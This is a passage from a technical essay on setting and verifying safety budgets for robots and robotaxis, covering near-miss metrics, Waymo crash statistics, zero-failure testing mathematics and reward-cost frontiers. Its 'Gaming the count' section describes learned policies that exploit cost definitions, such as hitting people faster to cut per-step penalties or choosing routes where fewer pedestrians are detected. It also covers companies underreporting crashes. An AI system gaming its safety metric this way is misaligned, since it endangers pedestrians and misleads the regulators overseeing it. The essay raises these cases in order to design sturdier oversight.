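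Researchers usually count a time to collision below about 1.5 seconds as a near miss, partly because a human driver with less time than that can barely react. Thresholds for post-encroachment time vary more. The US Federal Highway Administration's software for analyzing simulated traffic uses 5 seconds by default, while some studies use 1 or 1.5. Neither measure accounts for how severe a collision would be. A robot moving towards a wheelchair at 0.1 m/s from 10 centimeters away has a time to collision of one second, but could hardly hurt anyone.

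The evidence that near misses predict crashes is mixed. In 2008, the Federal Highway Administration compared simulated near misses with crash records at 83 intersections. The near misses explained about 41% of the variation in crashes, but ordinary models based on traffic volume did better. In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues analyzed a study that filmed the drivers of about 100 cars for a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. The frequencies of crashes and near-crashes were strongly related, but estimates from near-crashes understated how much risk factors such as inattention contributed to crashes.

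These studies are about human drivers. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second might pass safely at gaps that would be reckless for a person, so 1.5 seconds may be the wrong threshold for it. But near misses would be very useful if the relationship held. If the delivery robot had 200 near misses for every contact, a budget of 0.005 contacts per trip would correspond to one near miss per trip, which a company could check within days.

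A count that combines near misses with crashes can't be compared with human crash records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles in California, close to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It warns that its incidents include near misses and software anomalies, and that some happened outside California although the mileage covers only California. The similarity between the two figures is therefore weak evidence about how safe the autonomous vehicles are.

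### How much safer robotaxis are than people

Waymo's *Safety Impact* has the most recent figures for robotaxis. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
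| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the vehicle being compared | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues that found a smaller reduction, 68%, in crashes serious enough to report to the police. If a regulator required robotaxis to be four times as safe as people, which means a reduction of at least 75%, Waymo would pass on any outcome in the table but fail on police-reportable crashes.

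We can't fairly compare Waymo with human drivers on the broadest outcome, any contact at all, because people rarely report small bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Unreported human crashes affect the injury figure too. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for airbags or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those outcomes.

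The correction matters more for minor damage, where estimates of the unreported share are higher and less certain. Waymo's page gives 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. If the police recorded two minor-damage crashes per million miles, the true human rate would be 5.0 by the first estimate and 6.6 by the second. Whether a robotaxi with a rate of 5.5 was safer than human drivers would then depend on which estimate the analyst used.

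Analysts also have to decide which robotaxi crashes to include. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records wouldn't list such a car as involved. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits any crash that a Waymo car caused between other vehicles.

Jang found two further problems in the federal data. One is that a tow is often treated as a sign of a serious crash, but companies tow automated cars that can't resume driving by themselves, however slight the damage. The automated car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no serious reversing crashes remain.

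The other problem is that robotaxis often drive empty. Among 167 driverless crashes, 44% of those with a passenger aboard injured someone, compared with 14% of those without. Human-driven cars always have at least one person aboard, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injuries between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars do spare people from injury, but they also add miles without transporting anyone. Only 32.3 million of Waymo's 61.5 million deployment miles in California had passengers, so dividing all its crashes by passenger-carrying miles alone would almost double its crash rate.

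### Gaming the count

Training favors any behavior that increases reward without adding to the recorded cost. If the cost counts each contact once, the delivery robot has no reason to stop pushing after the first touch. If it counts each time step of contact, the robot can reduce the cost by hitting people faster and moving on. If the limit is on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, the robot could restart the count by leaving a forbidden zone for one step and going straight back in. A penalty for braking harder than 5 m/s² could teach a car to brake at 4.9 m/s² when a child runs into the road.

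A near-miss count is especially easy to game if it relies on the robot's own sensors. A near miss with a pedestrian the robot doesn't detect isn't counted, so training could favor routes where the robot detects fewer people. The ratio of counted near misses to contacts would then change, and the count would stop predicting contacts.

Companies can also influence the count. California's DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the 2023 crash before the part that showed the dragging. Companies also write the descriptions in federal crash reports. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. Damage locations showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang's method also classified 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment as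 not worth reporting to the police, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. This needn't be deception, since the form records airbags in a separate field, but anyone who relied on the descriptions would underestimate the harm.

NHTSA can fine companies up to $27,874 a day for each late or untruthful report, but it mostly depends on them to report their own crashes. Consumer Reports complains in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) that the 2025 changes did little about underreporting.

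Some definitions are harder to game. The federal rule covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system being on, so a company can't avoid a report by having the software hand over control just before impact. The rule also covers crashes that follow an unintended shutdown. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of a software error shutting down its driving system. A rule limited to crashes with the system running would not have covered that crash.

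It also helps if somebody outside the company creates the record. Hospitals record injuries, and people whose cars get hit file insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. These figures roughly agree with Waymo's own, so selective reporting is a less likely explanation for the company's results.

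A city could count every touch between the delivery robot and a person, whoever caused it, until the robot is back in its depot. The company could fit pressure sensors on all sides of the robot, and the city could print its own phone number on it and compare the calls with the company's records. Deaths and serious injuries are even harder to hide, but they are so rare that a city would need far more trips to measure their rate.

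## Whether testing can show that a very low budget is met

A hundred trips without a contact would be weak evidence that the delivery robot meets a budget of 0.005 contacts per trip. Fast, which has four times as many contacts as that budget allows, completes 100 trips without one about 13% of the time. The city needs a test long enough that a robot over the budget would almost certainly have a contact.

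### The zero-failure rule

Let $p$ be the highest acceptable probability of a contact on a trip. If trips are independent and the robot's true rate is $p$ or higher, the chance of $n$ trips without a contact is at most $(1-p)^n$. To have 95% confidence, the city makes the test long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

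The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The table assumes a test fleet of 100 robots that each make 20 trips a day, or 100 aircraft that fly continuously.

| Limit | Testing without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 contacts per trip | 600 trips | Less than a day |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip | 60,000 trips | 30 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per trip | 60 million trips | 82 years |
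| 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

The limits on deaths and contacts in the middle rows come from the EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles. The last row gives aviation's limit for one type of catastrophic failure.

If the robot hits somebody during the test, the city needs more trips to show that the budget is met. If each trip has probability $p$ of a contact, the chance of at most one contact in $n$ trips is about $e^{-np}(1+np)$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is 4.74. For a budget of 0.005, the city would need about 950 trips with one contact, instead of 600 with none. With three contacts, it would need about 1,550.

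Before testing starts, the city should decide how many contacts to allow. If it plans for 600 trips but extends the test to 950 whenever it sees one contact, a robot right at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The rule also fails many robots that meet the budget. Steady's contact rate is exactly the budgeted 0.005, but it would fail the 600-trip test 19 times out of 20. Even Slow, whose contact rate is a fifth of the budget, would fail about 45% of the time. If the city instead allowed three contacts in 1,550 trips, Slow would pass about 93% of the time. A company that wants to pass reliably has to build a robot with a contact rate well below the budget or pay for a longer test.

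### Flight software and the limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of calculation to software that controls aircraft. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, and assumed that the chance of failure stayed constant over time. One copy would then run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

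*Reliability growth models* use the failures that programmers have already found and fixed to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

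Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate $\lambda$, treating all values as equally plausible, and then sees $t$ hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another $s$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda \;=\; \frac{t}{t+s}$$

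When $s = t$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered reliability growth models, models of a system's internal structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these with testing supports stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their retrospective 20 years later, that requirements of this kind had prompted the original paper.

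### How many miles a driverless car needs

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked the same question about cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from American figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
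| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance that cars that are actually 20% safer will fail the test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

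Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these figures low. They treated the human rate as known exactly, although many crashes go unreported and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that manufacturers couldn't prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

### What 271 million robotaxi miles can show

At the time, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, just short of 275 million, Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure for deaths. Its fleet had covered 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so at about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July.

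Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to test for common outcomes. At the human rate, they would have been in about 1,000 injury crashes, but they were in about 180. That difference is too large to be chance, though it depends on how analysts correct for unreported human crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a large difference in only about 50 million miles of driving.

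Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are rarer, but the difference from human drivers is still clear. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer of them than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is 7.75 crashes per 271.3 million miles, or about 0.029 per million miles, which is roughly a seventh of the human rate.

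Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough to compare their rate with that of human drivers. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even that record would barely show that the cars kill no more often than human drivers do. If one crash was fatal, the limit would be 1.75, and if all three were, 2.86. The comparison with the American rate is rough because that rate counts deaths on all roads, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

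How long testing takes to give an answer depends on how safe the cars actually are. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers and the same chance of success. The first row comes from their work. The other rows are calculated with exact probabilities, because their approximation becomes inaccurate when the expected number of deaths is small.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed | Further years at 200 million miles a year |
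|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion | 55 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 8 |
| 80% | 0.6 billion | 1.5 |

If the cars reduce deaths as much as they reduce injuries, Waymo could probably show the reduction in deaths by early 2028, and sooner if the fleet keeps growing. That is far less time than the "half a millennium" Kalra and Paddock gave for the 20% case. But they were right about testing before release, since Waymo's miles come from a service that was already carrying passengers.

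### Software updates and new conditions

The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo pools the data because splitting it would make each comparison less precise, and it notes that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the service so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

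Suppose a company replaced its software every quarter and drove 50 million miles with each version. Even if nobody died, those miles could only show that the current version causes fewer than 6 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. The company could still compare injury crashes, because human drivers would have almost 190 of them in that distance.

Learned systems make the problem worse because retraining can change every number inside a neural network, and with it the robot's behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. In conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that changing one rule can't affect braking, so earlier evidence about braking still counts. After retraining, a cautious city would restart the count, which is practical for 600 trips but not for 60 million. Waymo assesses each new release against its own approval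 criteria before using it, so the case for the latest version depends on those assessments as well as on the miles driven.

New conditions have a similar effect. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no cities that get much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. If six of the delivery robot's 600 test trips were in snow, the city could conclude only that the robot's contact rate in snow is below about 39%.

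The simple calculation is still useful as a best case. One researcher defends it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, on the grounds that it assumes "invariance of everything". If a company has too little evidence even when every past mile counts in full, its claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Starting with some confidence

The same researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. Manufacturers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and these give some reason to believe it is safe, although it is hard to decide how much.

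*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor use this earlier confidence without claiming to know more than they do. Suppose the limit is $p$, and the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the engineers achieved a stricter goal, $\varepsilon$. The assessor has no other opinion about the failure rate. The method then picks the least favorable set of beliefs that fits this statement. It puts all of the confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, and the rest just above $p$, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After $n$ trips without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

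$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

To reach 95% confidence, the assessor therefore needs

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

For a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per trip and an engineering goal ten times stricter, the results are as follows.

| Confidence before testing | Trips needed without a death |
|---|---|
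| 10% | 114 million |
| 50% | 65 million |
| 90% | 17 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 50% confident before testing that the budget is met needs slightly more trips than the zero-failure rule requires, because the method assumes the worst about everything else. Starting at 90% saves almost three-quarters of the testing, but most of the final confidence then comes from before the first trip, so the conclusion depends on whether the 90% was justified. Design reviews and a good record with similar robots might justify it, but nobody can test whether the starting figure should have been 60% instead.

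A single death also makes the assessor's earlier confidence $\theta$ useless in the calculation. The least favorable beliefs would then place that confidence on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the death disproves. To avoid this, the assessor has to add another assumption, such as a lowest plausible failure rate.

### Testing the parts separately

A company could instead test each part of the robot against its own share of the target. If the robot has a separate emergency brake, the target might allow the policy one contact in 200 trips and the brake one failure in 100 encounters. Testing both limits under the zero-failure rule takes 600 trips and 300 staged encounters, or 900 tests instead of 60,000.

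This works only if the staged encounters resemble the ones in which the policy fails. Suppose the policy mostly hits people who step out from behind parked cars, and the brake is too slow for half of them. The true rate could then be around one contact in 400 trips, even though the brake had passed all 300 tests with people in plain view. The company could avoid this problem by testing the brake only in encounters that the policy had got wrong. But the policy gets an encounter wrong only once in 200 trips, so collecting 300 of them would take about 60,000 trips.

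Butler and Finelli found the same circularity in flight software, where engineers hoped to improve reliability by having separate teams write versions of a program that would then vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate of joint failures is one in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate that rate by a factor of more than 300.

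Joint failures are common in practice. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed one such design, explained in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, which pairs a complex system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex system fails on one trip in 200 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, the chance of both failing on a trip is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a faultless backup works on every trip, including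 those where the complex system fails. But the 1% is again a judgment, and a robot's brake can contain no faults and still fail to stop the robot on ice.

### Simulating rare events

Simulation removes the problem of time. If a computer can simulate a half-hour trip in one second, 1,000 computers can run 60 million trips in about 17 hours. Engineers can shorten this time further by concentrating on dangerous situations and weighting the results by how often those situations occur.

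Suppose the delivery robot could kill somebody only when a child runs out just in front of it, and that this happens on one trip in 10,000. The robot then meets a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per trip if it kills the child in at most one such encounter in 2,000. About 6,000 simulated encounters without a death would show that it meets the limit.

When engineers don't know which situations are dangerous, they can use *splitting*, a method that reaches a rare event in stages. They save every simulated trip in which the robot comes within two meters of a person, then restart each from that moment many times with different random events. They repeat this for the trips that come within half a meter, and so on. If the three stages before a fatal impact each have a probability of 1 in 100, and 1 in 20 of the resulting impacts is fatal, the overall probability is

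$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

In the best case, about 32,000 simulated runs would estimate this to within roughly 40%. Ordinary simulation would need about 480 million trips.

Both methods measure the robot's behavior only in the simulator. If one real trip in a million includes a situation that nobody simulated, such as a person lying under a blanket, and the robot always kills that person, the true death rate is at least 20 times the limit. More simulated trips would never reveal this. Splitting also tends to miss failures that happen without warning, because it builds on trips that already look dangerous.

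Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because no human crash would include them.

### Relying on near misses

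With 200 near misses for every contact, a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip corresponds to one near miss in 100 trips. The city could check this near-miss rate with 300 trips instead of 60,000.

But someone has to measure the ratio, and by Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. A robot at the limit would need almost 2 million trips to have 96 contacts, over 30 times as many as the city needs to test the contact rate directly.

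The company could measure its ratio on a less safe robot, such as Reckless, which would have 96 contacts in under 1,000 trips. But it would have to assume that the ratio is the same for a robot with 2,000 times fewer contacts. Butler and Finelli warn against such extrapolation because a model that works for unreliable systems may not work for very reliable ones. The safer robot may no longer have the ordinary collisions that follow near misses, but still have the rare ones that happen because it never detects the person. Near misses are more useful as a warning that something has changed than as proof that the robot meets a limit.

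### Whether an unprovable target is useless

If no test can confirm a target, a company can publish an impressive number without risking that a test will contradict it before launch. Butler and Finelli saw two options for life-critical software, relaxing the requirement until tests could confirm it or giving up on measuring whether the software met it, and found neither appealing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

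A budget can influence a design even if testing can't show that the budget is met. If a robot's policy averages 0.005 contacts per trip and the budget is 0.00005, the contact rate is 100 times too high. A little more training is unlikely to close that gap, so a company has reason to add an emergency brake or slow the robot down.

A very low limit is also much easier to disprove than to confirm. If the robots cause fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per trip, the chance of any death in the first million trips is under 5%, so one death in that period would be strong evidence that the company had missed its target. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would complete a million trips in 100 days, but it would need at least 16 years to confirm the limit. The same fleet could confirm a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip in six days. If the company had published only a penalty weight, no number of deaths would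 contradict it.

This kind of monitoring exposes the public to a robot that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can help set the size of each stage. If each stage adds a tenth to the trips already completed without a death, it has about a 91% chance of passing without one. Going from 600,000 trips to 60 million would take 49 such stages, so a city that wanted to expand faster would have to accept more risk per stage or find other evidence.

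The city could also require the company to publish the limit it has demonstrated on the death rate alongside its target. After 600,000 trips without a death, the company would report a target of one death in 20 million trips and a demonstrated limit of one in 200,000.

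## Choosing a budget from a reward–cost frontier

The *reward–cost frontier* is the set of best achievable pairs of reward and cost. A councillor choosing between budgets of 0.005 and 0.02 contacts per trip could use it to see how much reward the stricter budget gives up. If the councillor had to put a price on a contact instead, the frontier would show how many contacts that price leads to. The company would train policies at many budgets and publish the results with the shadow price at each point, and the city would choose a point.

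This might satisfy supporters of budgets, because the city gets a limit on contacts, and supporters of prices, because it sees how much reward it gives up for that limit. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), which uses the more general term *Pareto front*, argues that a frontier greatly simplifies the decision because people know the consequences of each option in advance. They can also change their minds later without anyone training a new policy.

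### The delivery robot's frontier

The table orders the robot's four policies from safest to most dangerous. The price per death is again based on assumed values of $10 per reward point and one death per 10,000 contacts.

| Policy | Contacts per 1,000 trips | Reward per trip | Points gained per extra contact, compared with the row above | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 6.0 | – | – |
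| Steady | 5 | 8.0 | 500 | $50 million |
| Fast | 20 | 9.0 | 67 | $6.7 million |
| Reckless | 100 | 9.5 | 6 | $0.6 million |

Someone who saw only a budget of 0.02, or only the weight of 50 that selects the same policy, wouldn't know that the city could prevent three-quarters of the contacts by giving up a ninth of the reward. The table also shows that no budget below 0.001 is achievable and that, beyond Steady, preventing each further contact means giving up much more reward.

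It can also settle some arguments. If one councillor values avoiding a contact at 100 points and another at 400, they can see that they both want Steady. A councillor who wants at most 2.5 contacts per 1,000 trips can see that this limit means paying $50 million per death avoided, and might then accept Steady or decide that the official American figure is too low.

### Training a policy for each budget

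The simplest way to compute a frontier is to train separately at each budget. This used to be slow, but Tomilin and colleagues report that a 500-million-step training run on one task takes about 13 minutes in their simulator on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 20 budgets with ten runs each would take about 43 hours.

Engineers can fill the gaps between budgets by running different policies on different trips. Averaging two policies' actions within a trip is riskier, because if one policy would pass a pedestrian on the left and the other on the right, the average of the two drives straight at the pedestrian.

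Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of blending on simulated robots. They trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. They compared blending with two ways of training a single policy that takes the budget as an input, so a user can change it without retraining.

The simpler method adds the budget to the policy's inputs. The paper's method first learns to estimate the reward and cost that will follow each action under any given budget. It then calculates which actions would yield the most reward within each budget and trains one network to take them. The table shows how far the average cost exceeded the budget, counting results within budget as zero.

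| Task | Blended policies (TRPO-Lagrangian) | Budget added as an input (SAC-Lagrangian) | Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Car, circling | 7.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Drone, circling | 6.6 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Drone, running | 48.0 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.2 | 8.5 | 3.1 |

Blending failed badly on the running drone, where training at six budgets instead of three still left an average excess of 30. Blending did best on the four-legged robot, though with slightly less reward than the new method. The new method was the most consistent, but its excess of 3 is nearly a third of the strictest budget tested.

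### Policies that learn from recorded data

Several later methods learn from recorded data, which suits systems that can't safely practice. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait to learn navigation. Its method estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action. While the ship is under way, the method rules out every action whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget, then picks the most rewarding of the others.

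Subtracting each cost from the budget works when actions have predictable results, but not when chance affects them. A delivery robot with a budget of 0.005 contacts would have −0.995 left after one contact and could not restore the balance afterwards. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random.

In another approach, *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a network to predict the next action in recorded episodes, given the reward and cost that followed. An engineer then enters the desired reward and cost, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded such results.

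Requesting a particular reward and cost works poorly when few recorded episodes resemble the request. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the gap between the requested and actual results, and the bound gets looser as matching episodes get rarer. A user who asks for very low cost and high reward may therefore get neither. The average cost of the paper's improved version stayed within budget on many tasks, but was 2.46 times the budget on one where a car drives in circles.

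A policy can ignore the budget and still have a good average. Bai and colleagues test each policy at three budgets, such as 20, 40 and 80, and average the ratios of cost to budget. A policy that always had a cost of 30 would have ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for an average of 0.875. It would count as safe, although it exceeded the strictest budget and didn't adjust to the other two. A city should ask for the result at each budget separately.

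*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) switches between trained policies to suit a limit set after training, and *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts to unfamiliar tasks under an adjustable budget.

An adjustable budget would let the city set a stricter limit near schools or tighten it after an accident. It would also let the company loosen the limit without telling anyone, so the city would need a record of the settings.

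### Searching over weights

Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats reward and safety as two goals and looks for good policies at every balance between them. Many of its methods use weights to set that balance. For example, *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one network that generates a separate policy for every possible weight. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for policies that can handle different tasks as well as different preferences.

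A search over weights can miss useful policies. Suppose the delivery robot had a fifth policy with 0.01 contacts and 8.2 points per trip. Mixing Steady and Fast earns 8.33 points at that contact rate, so the search would not select the fifth policy at any weight. But if the city required the robot to use the same policy on every trip, the fifth policy would be the best choice under a budget of 0.01. Training at that budget could find it.

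### Letting the budget move during training

A city may not want to study a frontier for every machine it licenses. *Resilient constrained learning* automates the choice. The user sets a starting limit $d_0$ and a function $h(u)$ for how bad it is to loosen that limit by $u$. Training then looks for the amount of loosening at which the shadow price equals the marginal cost of loosening further:

$$V'(d_0+u) = h'(u)$$

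*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) adds one step to the usual Lagrangian loop. In each round, the algorithm loosens the limit if the penalty weight is higher than $h'(u)$ and tightens it if the weight is lower. Limits that are hard to meet therefore loosen more than easy ones. If $h$ is linear, its slope acts as a fixed penalty weight.

With the quadratic function $h(u) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$, the budget loosens by the penalty weight divided by $\beta$, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives. Suppose the city initially sets the delivery robot's budget at 0.0005 contacts per trip, which no policy can meet.

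| β | Final budget | Policy | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0072 | Steady, with Fast on one trip in seven | 8.14 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | Steady | 8.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.003 | Slow and Steady on half the trips each | 7.0 |

In the last row, for example, the shadow price between Slow and Steady is 500, so the budget loosens by 500/200,000 = 0.0025.

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning. In one small simulation, a robot had to spend as much time as possible in a main area and a minimum time in two others, but the minimums were impossible to meet. An ordinary method produced a policy that neglected the main area altogether, while the resilient method relaxed the minimums and divided the robot's time among all three areas.

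This is useful when engineers don't know what is achievable, but it makes the budget much less informative, because the public can't know the final limit in advance and $\beta$ is even harder to interpret than a penalty weight. Doubling the reward units while leaving $\beta$ at 10,000 would also raise the final budget from 0.0072 to 0.0138. The city would need to publish the final budget, and probably a ceiling that the budget could never exceed.

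### How people choose between trade-offs

Researchers have compared ways of choosing from a frontier since the 1970s, mostly in *interactive optimization*, where a person states a preference, the software proposes a solution and the person adjusts. In 1975 Jyrki Wallenius compared two such methods with unstructured trial and error. In one of the methods, people had to say how much of one goal they would trade for a little more of another, which amounts to stating a shadow price. People found this difficult, and trial and error did surprisingly well.

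In other methods, people state *aspiration levels*, the results they would like to achieve on each goal. In 1997, John Buchanan described a simple method of this kind called GUESS, which had done well in experiments against more sophisticated methods. This is modest evidence for having people state levels, as they do when they set a budget, and showing them the rate at which reward trades off against cost instead of asking them to specify it, though none of these experiments was about safety.

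An aspiration level is also only a target, which the suggested policy may miss. Suppose a councillor asks for 9 points per trip and 3 contacts per 1,000 trips, which no policy can achieve together. For each goal, GUESS scores a policy by the fraction of the gap between the worst value on the frontier and the requested value that it closes. It then picks the policy whose lower score is highest. Here it would suggest a mixture of Steady and Fast with about 15 contacts per 1,000 trips, nearly five times the request. If the company left Reckless off the frontier, the worst contact rate would be lower and the suggested rate would fall to about 8. A councillor who wants no more than 3 contacts per 1,000 trips should enter that figure as a budget.

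There is little direct evidence about people choosing between learned policies in this way. Yao and colleagues chose the 13 test budgets themselves, and multi-objective researchers usually score a frontier against a range of simulated preferences. In the lunar lander study, practitioners saw how well their weights agreed with an expert but did not see a frontier.

*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) comes closer to what a city would need. Because choosing a weight directly is often unrealistic, it proposes a tool that would show officials the projected results of epidemic policies at several weights, with uncertainty bands. An obvious next step would be to take an experiment comparing budgets, weights and prices, add a group that sees the frontier, and test whether its members make more stable choices.

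### Missing policies and unreliable prices

A published frontier shows what the training algorithm found, which may be far from what is possible. Tomilin and colleagues changed one general training setting, the limit on how much the policy can change in each update. On a task where a robot pushes a block, this raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A city that saw only the earlier results would have badly overestimated how much reward it had to give up for safety.

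If poor training left Slow with 4 points per trip instead of 6, moving from Steady to Slow would appear to lose 1,000 points per contact avoided, twice as many as before. The company might not notice, especially if it had little reason to improve its safest policy. Algorithms can also miss whole sections of a frontier. *C-MORL* (2024) found that a rival method had barely explored one of two directions in which a simulated robot could move, so users who preferred that direction got worse policies.

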